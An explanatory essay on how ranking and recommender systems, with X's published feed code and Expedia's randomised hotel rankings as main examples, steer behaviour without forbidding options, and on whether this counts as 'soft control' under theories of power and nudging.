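# Soft Control by Ranking and Recommender Systems

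## How a ranking is made

A ranking system is software that decides which items a person sees and in what order. Search engines, social media feeds, online shops and job boards all use one. Some ranking systems respond to a query, while a recommender system predicts what a particular person will respond to and shows it to them without a query. Neither kind forbids much. A shopper can click through to the ninth page of results, and a reader can go directly to the profile of someone whose posts the feed left out. Most people don't, which gives whoever sets the order a good deal of influence over what others read, buy and apply for. This is soft control, which means directing what people do by changing how visible, easy or rewarding their options are, without forbidding any.

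Most companies keep their ranking code private, but the social network X (formerly Twitter) published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023. It released newer versions in 2025 and 2026, and in August 2026 added the numerical weights that the 2025 version had left out. X's feed is therefore the best-documented example of a process that other large platforms follow in broadly the same order. However, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where it depends on a model, list or setting that X had not released. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

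### Collecting candidates and predicting reactions

A large platform's catalogue can contain hundreds of millions of items (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026), too many for a single ranking model to evaluate every time someone opens an app. So the system first selects a small pool of candidates, using a rough method that needs little computation. In X's 2025 code, the pool held about 1,700 posts.

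Some of those posts come from accounts the user follows. In the notes that accompany its code, X (2026) describes a similarity search that finds the rest. One neural network turns the user's history (what they liked, replied to and shared) into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts past a certain age, and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A post that isn't in the pool can't appear, however well it would have scored.

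For each remaining post, a larger model estimates how likely the viewer is to react in various ways, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, clicking on it, following the author, muting, blocking or reporting. X's notes list fifteen such reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the August 2026 code, counts about sixty. The model scores every post separately, so a post's forecasts don't depend on which other posts are in the pool.

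### The weighted score

The system now has a row of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted chance of one reaction, such as a like, and w₁ is how much that reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

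Suppose a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. Which one goes on top depends entirely on the weights:

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A like and a reply count the same (1 and 1) | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| A reply counts ten times a like (1 and 10) | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |
| X in 2023 (0.5 and 13.5) | 0.185 | 0.425 | B |
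| X in August 2026 (0.5 and 5) | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |

The order reversed because someone changed a weight. The posts and forecasts stayed the same, and nobody banned post A. With these forecasts, the order reverses when a reply counts for more than three likes.

Weights can also be negative. In the August code, a report carries a weight of −234. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report post B lowers its score under X's current weights from 0.17 to −0.064, which puts A back on top. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight multiplies the *predicted chance* that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made, so the widespread claim, based on the 234 figure, that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. The weights also make up for how common each reaction is. Reports are so rare that without a huge weight they would never affect the order. For the same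 reason, a weight of 5 on replies doesn't quite mean that X values a reply at ten likes.

A and B are a finely balanced pair, so it is easy to read too much into them. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm, applied it to a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, and then swapped in the August 2026 weights, which cut the reply weight by more than half. The order of the posts hardly changed, probably because posts that attract one reaction tend to attract the others too. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.995, where 1 would mean identical. Their reconstruction covers only likes, replies, reposts and quotes, so it doesn't show what changing the negative weights would do. A platform that wants a noticeably different feed may have to change the weights a lot, or change something other than the weights.

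### Rules, display and learning

After the model scores the posts, a set of rules adjusts the scores. The model scores each post separately, so the eight best posts may all come from the same person. X therefore lowers the scores of an author's additional posts. The author's best post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 percent, the one after that 43.75 percent, and so on towards a floor of 25 percent. Another rule cuts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 25 percent. To give newcomers a chance, a third rule lifts one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place.

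Ranking rules can favour users who pay. Anyone can buy a blue checkmark on X by subscribing. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer applied these multipliers. The prediction model still used the checkmark as an input, but they could not determine its influence.

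Other rules demote an item, lowering its place or its reach without removing it. X's August code runs 26 checks only on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so a post can still reach its author's followers while the system keeps it out of everyone else's feed, and the author may never notice. Social Media Today reported that X has begun testing a tool that lets some users download the labels on their own posts, including labels that limit visibility.

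X then selects 50 posts for display and shows 35 of them, keeping the rest as spares because some will fail a last round of visibility checks. It puts suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth slot. It adds advertisements last, and may reorder ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits next to something the advertiser won't object to.

Finally, the system records what the viewer did. Those reactions become part of the history from which it makes its next forecasts, and they serve as training data for later versions of the model. It learns this way only about things it chose to show. A post that nobody saw leaves no trace of how people would have reacted to it. Engineers meanwhile keep changing the weights by hand, and often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

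### Ranked and chronological feeds

The usual alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting what the user will like. X offers one under the name "Following". European Union law requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and a chronological feed is a simple way to comply.

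A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours people who post often and people who post just before their followers look. It also copes badly with large volumes of posts, which is the standard argument for ranking. Someone who follows two thousand accounts sees whatever was posted in the last half hour. Machidon's *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) is otherwise highly critical of recommender systems, but it accepts that there is now too much content for a chronological feed to work well.

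Researchers use the chronological feed as a baseline for studying ranked feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit that ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election and compared the chronological feed with the ranked For You feed. The For You feed contained significantly more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. This is good evidence about what the ranked feed shows but weaker evidence about the scoring formula. The For You feed also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison can't separate the effect of which posts the system considers from the effect of how it orders them.

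### Who asks, who pays, and what the system maximises

Quite different businesses use the same machinery. A ranking system's objective is the quantity its engineers build it to maximise, and this tends to depend on how the business makes money.

| System | What sets it off | Who mainly pays | Usual objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | A query | Advertisers | Relevance to the query, estimated from clicks and from human raters |
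| Social feed | Opening the app | Advertisers | Engagement |
| Marketplace | A query, or a visit to a product page | Sellers, through commissions and paid placement | Sales or revenue |
| Job board | A search, or an email alert | Employers | Clicks or applications, sometimes hires |
| Advertising auction | An empty slot on a page that someone has opened | Advertisers | Revenue from the slot |

In search, the query gives the operator a fairly clear idea of what the person wants, and a bad answer is easy to spot. A feed has no query to judge its results against. Job boards are difficult in a different way, because an application succeeds only if the employer also says yes, and a vacancy, unlike a video, is no longer available once someone fills it.

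Although money openly decides advertising auctions, they use nearly the same arithmetic as other rankings. In a simple auction, the weighted score includes only one predicted reaction, the click, and the bid is its weight. If a bank offers $2 per click and the system predicts that one viewer in a hundred will click, showing its advertisement is worth 2 cents on average. If a shoe shop offers only 50 cents per click but the system predicts that five viewers in a hundred will click, showing its advertisement is worth 2.5 cents, so the shoe shop gets the slot.

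### Why platforms maximise engagement

Engagement means recorded reactions, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Social platforms rely on it mainly because they can collect billions of reactions without asking anyone to fill in a survey. "Engagement is easy to measure," says Ziv Epstein, a researcher at MIT, in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The article describes a study he led, which found that what X users engage with can differ from what they say they value. Reactions also show what people do, which engineers often trust more than what people say about themselves.

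YouTube used to rank videos largely by how often people clicked on them. Around 2011 and 2012 it switched to how long people watched. Gamba and colleagues set out two explanations. The first is that ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas a person who watches to the end has presumably found something worth watching. The second is that more time on the site means more advertisements shown, and YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business viable. Both may well be true. Either motive would have led to the same switch, so the switch isn't evidence of whose interests the company had in mind.

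Clicks and viewing time are also attractive measures because they show the effect of a change to a feed within days. It takes far longer to find out whether a new hire stays in the job, or whether a user is glad a year later to have spent evenings on the feed. A company that tests software changes every week will therefore judge them by the measures available on that schedule.

### How to measure what a ranking does

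The standard way to run such a test is a randomised experiment. The company (or a researcher) randomly assigns people to two groups, gives one group the changed ranking and leaves the other with the old one. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives results of this kind for a new candidate-finding system on TikTok. The system raised engagement with the type of content it was built to find by about 4.1 percent, and overall engagement by 0.0111 percent. Platforms have the enormous number of users needed to detect an effect as small as the second one, but outside researchers mostly do not.

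Studies often report their effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. If people spend an average of 30 minutes a day in an app, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, then an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is two minutes. Using this unit lets researchers compare effects on things as different as minutes, wages and answers to a questionnaire. For anything that follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

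Ordinary click records can't show how much an item's position affects its clicks, because they contain only the order that people actually saw. Suppose the first result in a list gets 30 clicks per hundred viewers and the fifth gets 6. A higher position does attract clicks by itself, but the system put the first item there because it was predicted to get more clicks, and it would probably have beaten the fifth item wherever the two were placed. An experimenter can separate these effects by randomizing the item's position. If it gets 30 clicks per hundred viewers at the top and 18 when randomly placed fifth, then position accounts for 12 of the original 24-click gap, and the difference between the two items accounts for the other 12.

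## What soft control is, and how it differs from bans, advice and manipulation

In that example, the top position alone gave an item 12 extra clicks per hundred viewers. Nobody ordered those 12 people to click, and there was no way to identify them afterwards. Calling this "control" is contentious, especially since the phrase "soft control" has several origins and writers use it to mean somewhat different things.

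### Where the term comes from

Terranova (2004), a sociologist of media, used "Soft Control" as a chapter title in *Network Culture*, a book about the internet. She drew on experiments in artificial life, robotics and neural networks, in which many simple units interact to produce a pattern that no one dictated. *theory21c part 2* (2015), a critical essay on the book in Public Seminar, quotes her account, in which whoever runs such a system controls it by writing the rules for how neighbouring units interact, choosing the starting conditions, and building the "fitness functions" that determine which results survive. A ranking system's objective plays much the same part as a fitness function. The essay objects that words like "self-organising" draw attention away from whoever owns the machine and wrote its code, which is also a fair objection to much of what is said about feeds.

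Control engineers came to the phrase separately. In *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, Han, Li and Guo (2010) asked how to turn a flock of birds without giving orders or changing the birds' habits. In their model, each bird keeps adopting the average heading of the birds near it. The researchers add one bird of their own, a "shill", which the others treat as an ordinary neighbour. At every step, the shill joins whichever bird is furthest off course and flies at an angle somewhat closer to the target, which pulls the local average towards the target. It can't simply fly in the target direction, because if its neighbours are all heading exactly the opposite way, one bird won't change the direction of the average. Han and colleagues proved that a single shill eventually turns a flock of any size to the target direction, provided the birds start out facing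 within the same half-circle. People are harder to steer than simulated birds that follow one rule, but the proof shows that steering a group doesn't in principle require commands.

Rosenblat and Stark (2016) brought the phrase "soft control" to platform work in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. They used it for Uber's hold over its drivers, whom the ride-hailing company steers with fares, maps and messages while telling them they are free to work when they like. They don't define the phrase, but they support it by citing Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello's *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), a study of how managers came to prefer self-motivated staff to closely supervised ones, and the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's short essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990).

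Deleuze never uses the term "soft control" in the essay. He contrasts institutions that enclose people, such as schools, barracks and factories, with a newer kind of control that follows people around in the open and keeps adjusting to them. He calls the enclosures "molds" and the newer control a "modulation". For example, he says that factories already paid bonuses, but the modern corporation keeps changing each salary through challenges, contests and group sessions. That description fits Uber well. His most vivid example, which fits less well, comes from Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where an electronic card opens every barrier but may fail on a certain day or between certain hours. A card that fails to open a barrier is a ban, however personal and temporary. But the computer behind the barriers, which tracks where everybody is and adjusts accordingly, does carry over to rankings.

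### Power without orders

Political scientists have argued about this kind of power since the 1960s. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) starts from a strict definition, in which A has power over B only if they want different things and B gives way for fear of what A will otherwise do. If a sentry shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" and a soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry hasn't exercised power. If an intruder runs on and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force rather than power. By this definition, ranking is not an exercise of power, because it involves no order or threat, and most people don't realise that anyone wants anything from them.

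Bachrach and Baratz thought their colleagues had missed something by studying only actual decisions. Powerful people can also confine politics to "safe" issues by shaping local values and procedures, which Bachrach and Baratz call nondecision-making. A council doesn't have to vote down a proposal that never reaches its agenda, and an item at the bottom of a ranking is in much the same position.

Lukes (2012), in an encyclopedia article, describes a third dimension of power beyond winning arguments and keeping matters off the agenda. The powerful may shape what people perceive and want, so that conflict never arises. This is the most worrying possibility for feeds and the hardest to establish, because people whose wants have been shaped by someone else may feel perfectly content.

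In *Code*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig listed architecture alongside law, social norms and markets as things that regulate behaviour. A speed bump, for example, slows traffic without a police officer. In software, the architecture is code, which its owner can change quickly.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, doubts that computers have created wholly new ways of exercising power, and separates the means of power from its modality. The means is the tool, such as a law, a parent's voice or an algorithm, and the modality is how someone uses it, for instance to coerce, nudge or remove an option. In these terms, a ranking system is a means and soft control is a modality. A company can use the same software to demote a post or delete it, and a supermarket can practise soft control through how it arranges its shelves.

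Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Search engines, shops and social networks are intermediaries that connect people to one another, and he describes several ways they confer this power. Their operators gain power over users, whose posts they can amplify or demote. Some users gain power over others, as when a feed brings a harasser an audience. Over the years, changes in how people deal with each other also add up to changes in markets, politics and friendship, though seldom the ones the designers intended.

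Lazar finds the power of large platforms distinctive because their operators can adapt to each of billions of people and also change how the platform works for all of them when one executive decides to. Laws and languages reach everyone but change slowly, while a human go-between, such as Iago in *Othello*, adapts to each victim but can work on only a few. Lazar compares laws to the banks of a river, which direct the water from outside, and intermediaries to the bonds between the water's molecules.

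### A definition in four conditions

An arrangement is soft control if it meets four conditions:

1. Every option stays permitted.
2. Someone sets how visible, costly or rewarding each option is, and could set it differently.
3. The setting shifts behaviour predictably across many people, even if no one can predict what a given person will do.
4. Overriding the arrangement takes effort.

Soft control must leave every option permitted, which excludes Guattari's card and a feature of Meta's virtual world Horizon, described by Lazar, that makes it impossible to enter another avatar's personal space. Someone must also be able to change the setting, which excludes language and custom, however much they shape what people do. Overriding a ranking often takes little effort, such as scrolling down, typing a name or changing a setting, but that effort can still matter a great deal if most people don't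 make it.

Must the person who arranges the options intend the result? In engineering, control normally implies a target, such as the heading the shill has to reach. A ranking system's target is its objective, but many of its effects are incidental. The 2024 audit of X found more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but this doesn't show that anyone at the company intended the difference.

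The definition of soft control requires that someone chose the arrangement and can change it, which rules out accidents. It does not require that they intended or foresaw the consequences, because a company could then escape the label by never looking into what its ranking does. Theorists of power have generally not insisted on intent either. Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes an earlier article by Bachrach and Baratz, which counts barriers to public debate as power whether people create them "consciously or unconsciously". Lukes adds that power can be hidden even from those who hold it. Intent may matter more for blame. Lazar raises a harder case, in which an advanced system makes decisions that its designers can neither foresee nor control. He would say that the system exercises power, though without moral responsibility. The definition still applies as long as the company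 can retrain the system or switch it off.

### Threats, nudges, manipulation and advice

A ban takes away permission, while coercion leaves people a choice but attaches a threat to one of the options. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the difference between a threat and an offer depends on a baseline. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, whereas an offer makes accepting better than it. The baseline is hard to choose because it could be what would normally happen or what the person has a right to expect.

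Choosing a baseline is unusually difficult for rankings. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a checkmark. To someone considering a subscription, this looks like an offer to gain readers for a fee. But a feed has a limited number of top places, so every subscriber who moves up pushes somebody else down, and an author who declines to pay ends up lower than before the scheme began. Whether X was selling a boost or charging people to avoid a demotion depends on which order counts as normal, and posts have no natural order.

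Coercion also requires communication. As Bachrach and Baratz point out, a threat works only on someone who knows what the other party expects. A marketplace that warns its sellers it will demote anyone who charges less on a rival site is coercing them, at least if they are entitled to their current places in the ranking. If it demotes a seller, it also exercises soft control over shoppers, who see a different order and don't know about the warning.

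Persuasion works through content, such as an argument, a picture or a plea, which the listener can consider and reject. A ranking mostly determines which persuaders reach an audience. It makes no argument itself, although people may take a high place as a sign of quality. Lazar makes a similar point about misinformation, which critics describe as manipulation by "the algorithm". Some person or bot produced the misleading post, and the intermediary gave them the opportunity and often the incentive.

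Soft control is most similar to the nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or greatly altering anyone's financial incentives, and that is easy to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge. Many rankings are nudges too, but soft control is broader. It also includes arrangements that are tiresome to avoid, and rewards such as bonuses. Thaler and Sunstein recommended nudges as a way to help people make better choices by their own standards, but the definition of soft control does not include that aim.

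How much control a nudge exerts depends partly on who sends it. Rosenblat and Stark observe that messages urging Uber's drivers to keep driving would be a form of advertising if the drivers were merely its customers, but the same messages carry more control when they come from an employer.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises and keeps updating. The canteen's fruit is in the same place for everyone, while a feed can change for each visitor based on what they did a minute ago. Lazar counts hypernudging as a kind of "pre-emptive" governance, which shapes people's options in advance instead of punishing them afterwards. He also notes that one can see it as differing more from ordinary nudging than Yeung allows, because it may serve to extract something from people instead of helping them.

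Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but most accounts involve bypassing a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Bachrach and Baratz class it with force because the victim has no choice, but that is too strong for content people can scroll past. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, ask whether recommendations are a form of soft power that undermines autonomy or only the online equivalent of word of mouth. Their answer depends partly on what autonomy means. On some accounts, people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own; on others, they must also respond sensibly to reasons. Someone who spends the evening watching videos she is glad to have watched is autonomous on the first kind of account, but might not be on the second.

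Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A misleading advertisement can violate that right even if an experienced user sees through it. So manipulation can occur without changing what anyone does, while soft control requires a change in behaviour. Soft control can also occur without manipulation, as when a shop openly sorts its goods by price. The distinction has legal consequences because the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive practices but has no general ban on steering.

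Good advice can also be soft control. If a doctor hands a patient a list of treatments with the best one first, the list is good advice, and it is also soft control if it meets the four conditions. Advice that the doctor gives aloud, without arranging the options, isn't soft control. The term describes how an influence works, and leaves open whether it is wrong or makes the person better off.

### Five cases

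An alphabetical directory hardly qualifies as soft control. Order has some effect even there, which is why tradesmen used to give their firms names like "AAA Plumbing". But the publisher follows a fixed rule and can't favour a particular firm without breaking it, and anyone who knows the name they want can turn straight to the page. If the publisher starts selling large boxed entries, it is setting how visible each firm is, and the directory clearly fits the definition.

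A spam filter meets all four conditions. The user may read anything in the spam folder, the mail company decides what goes there, most people never look, and checking takes effort. "Control" seems about the right word from the sender's side, though it is an odd word for something the user wants. A small business whose newsletters all land in spam loses most of its readers, although no one has forbidden it to write to them.

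A librarian's display table also meets the conditions, in a mild way. The librarian picks the books, borrowers take more of them than they otherwise would, and the rest of the collection is a short walk away. Everyone sees the same table and can tell that somebody chose what is on it.

A job on page 40 of the search results is a harder case for the definition. Reaching it takes 39 clicks, but the main obstacle is that jobseekers have no reason to think page 40 holds anything worth finding, and they can't weigh up the effort of reaching something they don't know about. Anyone may still apply, so this isn't a ban, although the employer would probably get about as few applications as under one.

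A company isn't controlling a person when its feed gives her exactly what she asked for. If she asks to see only posts about gardening, newest first, and the feed complies, she has set the order herself. But few feeds work like this. Feeds usually infer what people want from what they click on, which, as Epstein's study of X found, may not be what they say they value.

Mbioh (2025), in *Beyond possessive agency*, argues that the user's intention can't be cleanly separated from the platform's influence. On this view, recommender systems on YouTube and TikTok predict behaviour so well, and shape it so much, that wants emerge from the interaction between user and platform. This is partly right, since people do acquire tastes from what they see. But accurate prediction is weak evidence of influence, just as a weather forecast can be accurate without affecting the weather. Even if nobody can trace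 where a want came from, researchers can ask whether the woman would have read different things under a different ranking, and a randomised experiment can answer that on average for people like her.

### The argument that ranking is control

The case for calling ranking a form of control rests on four premises:

1. Attention is scarce, so people look at only a few of the options open to them.
2. The order of the options allocates that attention.
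3. The ranker sets the order for its own ends.
4. Leaving the ranking, or overriding it, is costly.

If all of these premises are true, the ranker directs part of what people do, for purposes that may not be their own, and people can't easily avoid it. Each premise can be disputed.

Scarce attention is also why people want rankings. Someone with ten minutes to spare and a million videos to choose from needs help, and Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that filtering can bring people's choices closer to their goals. A ranking may therefore increase what a person is able to do, but it still exerts control. People depend on it most when they can't look through the options themselves, and even an excellent ranking steers what they choose.

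The order of items might also merely reflect what people would pay attention to anyway, since systems put the items people are most likely to click at the top. Experimenters can test whether this is true of a given system by randomising positions.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions" suggests an objection to the claim that rankers pursue their own ends. Bachrach and Baratz explain the rule with a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept. All of them pass, yet the president has no power over Congress. Similarly, a feed that shows people only what they will like might have no power over them. The comparison works if the viewer would accept only one thing. But X's 2025 system narrowed some 1,700 candidates to a few dozen posts. If a viewer would happily have read several hundred of the candidates, her tastes ruled out the rest, and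 the company's weights and rules determined which of those several hundred she saw.

X's users can easily leave the ranked feed by opening the chronological one. Lazar thinks that people won't give up intermediaries because the benefits are too great, but satisfied customers also stay for the benefits. The best reply is that people stay on a network because their friends or customers are there, and they get the company's ranking along with them. This reply is weak for a reader who can switch to the chronological feed and keep the same friends, but much stronger for a seller, who can't change the order her buyers see.

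Someone who accepts all four premises may still find the conclusion trivial, because every list needs some order. Search results, menus and bookshelves all put something first. If setting an order counts as control, then the term covers every list and no longer distinguishes a feed from a phone book.

Part of the answer is that needing *some* order is different from needing *this* one. Every government has to spend its budget on something, and nobody concludes that finance ministers are powerless. The rest of the answer is that soft control comes in degrees. It is stronger when the order has a larger effect on what people do, when the ranker's interests conflict with theirs, when the result is hard to reverse, and when there is nowhere else to go. The five cases come out very differently on these measures, even on rough judgement:

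| Case | Size of effect | Conflict of interest | Reversing it | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical directory | Small for readers who know a name | None, unless the publisher sells better entries | Turn to another page | Other directories, search engines |
| Spam filter | Very large for senders | Little between the user and the mail company | Open the folder and mark the message as wanted | Other mail companies |
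| Display table | Probably small | Little | Walk to the shelves | The rest of the library |
| Job on page 40 | Large, since hardly anyone sees it | Greater if employers pay for high places | Search more narrowly, if one knows what to search for | Other job boards, which may not list the job |
| Feed that follows instructions | Large, but the user chose it | Little, unless the system also pursues engagement | Change the instructions | Other networks, without the same people |

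"Control" is a fair word where a large effect coincides with a conflict of interest and people have little chance of undoing the result or going elsewhere. It is a strong word for most display tables. No single column is enough to decide whether the word fits. A spam filter has a very large effect on senders, but hardly any of its users object, because they want what it does. A ranking built entirely for its owner's benefit would be harmless if it barely changed what anyone did.

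## Prominence: what a high place does to choice

How much a ranking changes behaviour depends on its position effects. A position effect is the difference that an item's place alone makes to its clicks or sales, such as the 12 extra clicks per hundred viewers in the earlier example. The simplest account of where this effect comes from is the examination model, which splits a click into two steps. The person has to look at the place where the item stands, and the item then has to appeal to them:

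chance of a click = chance that the person looks at the place × chance that the item appeals once seen

Suppose everyone looks at the first result and 40 percent of people look at the third. An item that appeals to 10 percent of those who see it gets 0.10 clicks per visit in first place (1.0 × 0.10). A better item, which appeals to 12 percent, gets 0.048 in third place (0.4 × 0.12). It would have to appeal to 25 percent to get as many clicks as the first item.

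Swapping the two items would raise their combined clicks only from 0.148 to 0.16 per visit, so the site has little to gain from getting the order right. The seller of the first item has much more at stake, because that item's clicks would fall from 0.10 to 0.04.

Under the model's assumptions, an item's rank affects whether people look at it, but not what they think of it once they have seen it. Testing this requires a random ranking, which few companies want to show their customers.

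### Expedia's random rankings

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order for some shoppers and in its usual order for others. It later released the records for a data-mining contest, and *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used them to measure the effects of a hotel's position in the list. The records cover 166,036 searches, almost a third of which showed hotels in random order. For each search, they include the first page of results (27 hotels on average), the hotels the shopper clicked on, and any booking.

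In the random lists, hotels in the top five places were about 6.2 percentage points more likely to be clicked than hotels below twentieth place. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. But once a shopper had opened a hotel's page, the chance of a booking was about the same wherever the hotel was listed, so hotels at the top sold more only because more people opened their pages.

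Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels nearer the top of the list got more clicks and more bookings per click. Results from lists in random order suggest that the extra bookings per click came from Expedia placing better hotels higher.

So rank affects attention more than judgement. A site can get people to open a bad hotel's page by moving it to the top, but apparently can't get them to like what they find there. Rank can still affect what they choose, because people choose only among the things they have looked at. The average search in the data included 1.1 clicks. Someone who opens a single page may judge that hotel fairly, book it, and never learn that a better one was further down.

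Ursu estimated the effect in money by fitting a model in which shoppers keep inspecting hotels as long as the likely gain outweighs the effort. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* gives an average position effect of $1.92, roughly what a shopper would pay to avoid going one place further down the list. Earlier estimates, from data without a random order, were as high as $35.

The records leave out searches without a click and contain too many that ended in a booking. That shouldn't distort the comparison between places in the ranking, but the results may not hold for people who looked at the list and left. The data are also old, and Ursu expected rankings to matter more as shopping moved to phones, where people search less patiently.

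### Which hotels gain most from a high place

The $1.92 is an average, and the effect of a high place varies greatly between hotels. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021; last revised March 2026) used the same random lists. Moving an average hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, from an average of 4.39 percent, and its chance of a booking by about 0.1 points, from an average of 0.27 percent. Both are increases of around 40 percent.

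Cheap hotels gained more than this and expensive ones less. Other things being equal, moving up one place brought a hotel near the bottom of the price range almost three times as many extra clicks, and about five times as many extra bookings, as a hotel near the top of the price range. Hotels that people tended to like for other reasons also gained more. The examination model predicts this pattern, because being seen more often adds more clicks for an item that people are more likely to click when they see it. In the example above, moving from third place to first adds 0.06 clicks for the item with an appeal of 0.10, and 0.072 for the item with an appeal of 0.12.

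This affects the conflict of interest between a travel site and its customers, because the site can earn more by promoting a cheap hotel than an expensive one, even though its commission is usually a share of the price. Suppose the commission is 10 percent, and the top place would bring a $120 hotel three extra bookings per thousand visitors and a $300 hotel only one. The site would earn an extra $36 by promoting the cheap hotel and $30 by promoting the expensive one.

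Whether real prices and position effects balance out this way is an empirical question. Greminger built a model of how shoppers scroll, click and book, and simulated several ways of ordering the same hotels. These are the results compared with a random order:

| Order | Site's revenue | Number of bookings | Benefit per shopper who books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | +1.4% | +1.8% | $2.15 |
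| Designed to maximise revenue | +10.5% | +9.8% | $9.30 |
| Designed to benefit shoppers | +5.9% | +12.1% | $12.20 |

Ranking hotels purely to make money gave shoppers about three quarters of the benefit they got from the ranking designed for them. A site earns no commission from shoppers who leave without booking, so it has a reason to put the hotels they want where they will find them.

The result depends on the site earning the same percentage from every hotel. It leaves out paid placement, and it may not hold for a site that ranks its own products above other companies' products. The simulations also take hotel prices as given, although the economist Eisfeld found that Expedia's ranking tends to increase price competition between hotels.

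Greminger's model also suggests that a very small cost is enough to stop people from looking further. The estimated cost of revealing one more hotel is about two cents, but shoppers stop because they are so unlikely to book the next hotel on the list that looking at it isn't worth even that.

### Good options that look unpromising

A hotel can also go unnoticed because it looks dull in the list. *Online Search and Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each product two scores. The search index measures how likely people are to inspect the product, which depends on its place in the list and how attractive it looks there. The utility index measures how good they find it after inspecting it. The paper proves that a shopper who inspects products in order of the search index, and stops when nothing left looks better than the best one found, will buy the product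 for which the lower of the two scores is highest.

A hotel with a utility index of 90 and a search index of 30 has a lower score of 30, so it loses to a mediocre hotel that scores 50 on both. If the site moves it up and its search index rises to 60, it wins. Compiani and colleagues call such products "diamonds in the rough". A famous hotel that scores 95 for search and 90 for utility gains nothing from a higher place, since its lower score stays at 90. A good place is also wasted on a hotel with a flashy photograph and disappointing rooms, scoring 90 for search and 20 for utility, because its lower score stays at 20. Shoppers are therefore better off if the site keeps some of the top places for good hotels they would otherwise miss, instead of listing hotels strictly from best to worst.

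Applied to the Expedia data, a ranking built on this idea raised consumer surplus (what the purchase is worth to buyers beyond what they pay) by 78 cents per search and revenue by 14 cents, compared with Expedia's own ranking. Listing hotels from best to worst raised consumer surplus by about 60 cents and revenue by about 2 cents. Only 3 or 4 percent of searches end in a purchase, so 78 cents per search comes to about $20 or more per buyer.

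Compiani and his co-authors nevertheless expected a site that cares only about revenue to act against shoppers' interests, because it would favour products with high margins. According to Greminger, a later version of their study found that a revenue-maximising order would harm shoppers substantially. Ursu, too, found that an order designed for shoppers would lower revenue in three of four destinations. Greminger attributes the disagreement to the models. The other two studies assume that shoppers see the whole list at once, whereas Greminger's shoppers have to scroll. The older kind of model better fits how clicks decline down the list, but it badly underestimates the decline in bookings. Since commissions come from bookings, Greminger's answer is probably the better one, though all three studies simulated shoppers' reactions to the new orders and didn't test the orders on real shoppers.

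They do agree that Expedia's ranking left room for improvement. But a ranking that serves customers badly may just be poorly designed, and isn't by itself evidence that the company was exploiting them.

### Effort or belief

People may favour the top of a list because going further down takes effort, or because they believe that whoever made the list put the best things first. Both explanations predict the same clicks until a company starts putting worse products on top. People who are saving effort will then keep clicking on those products, while people who trusted the order will eventually notice and look elsewhere.

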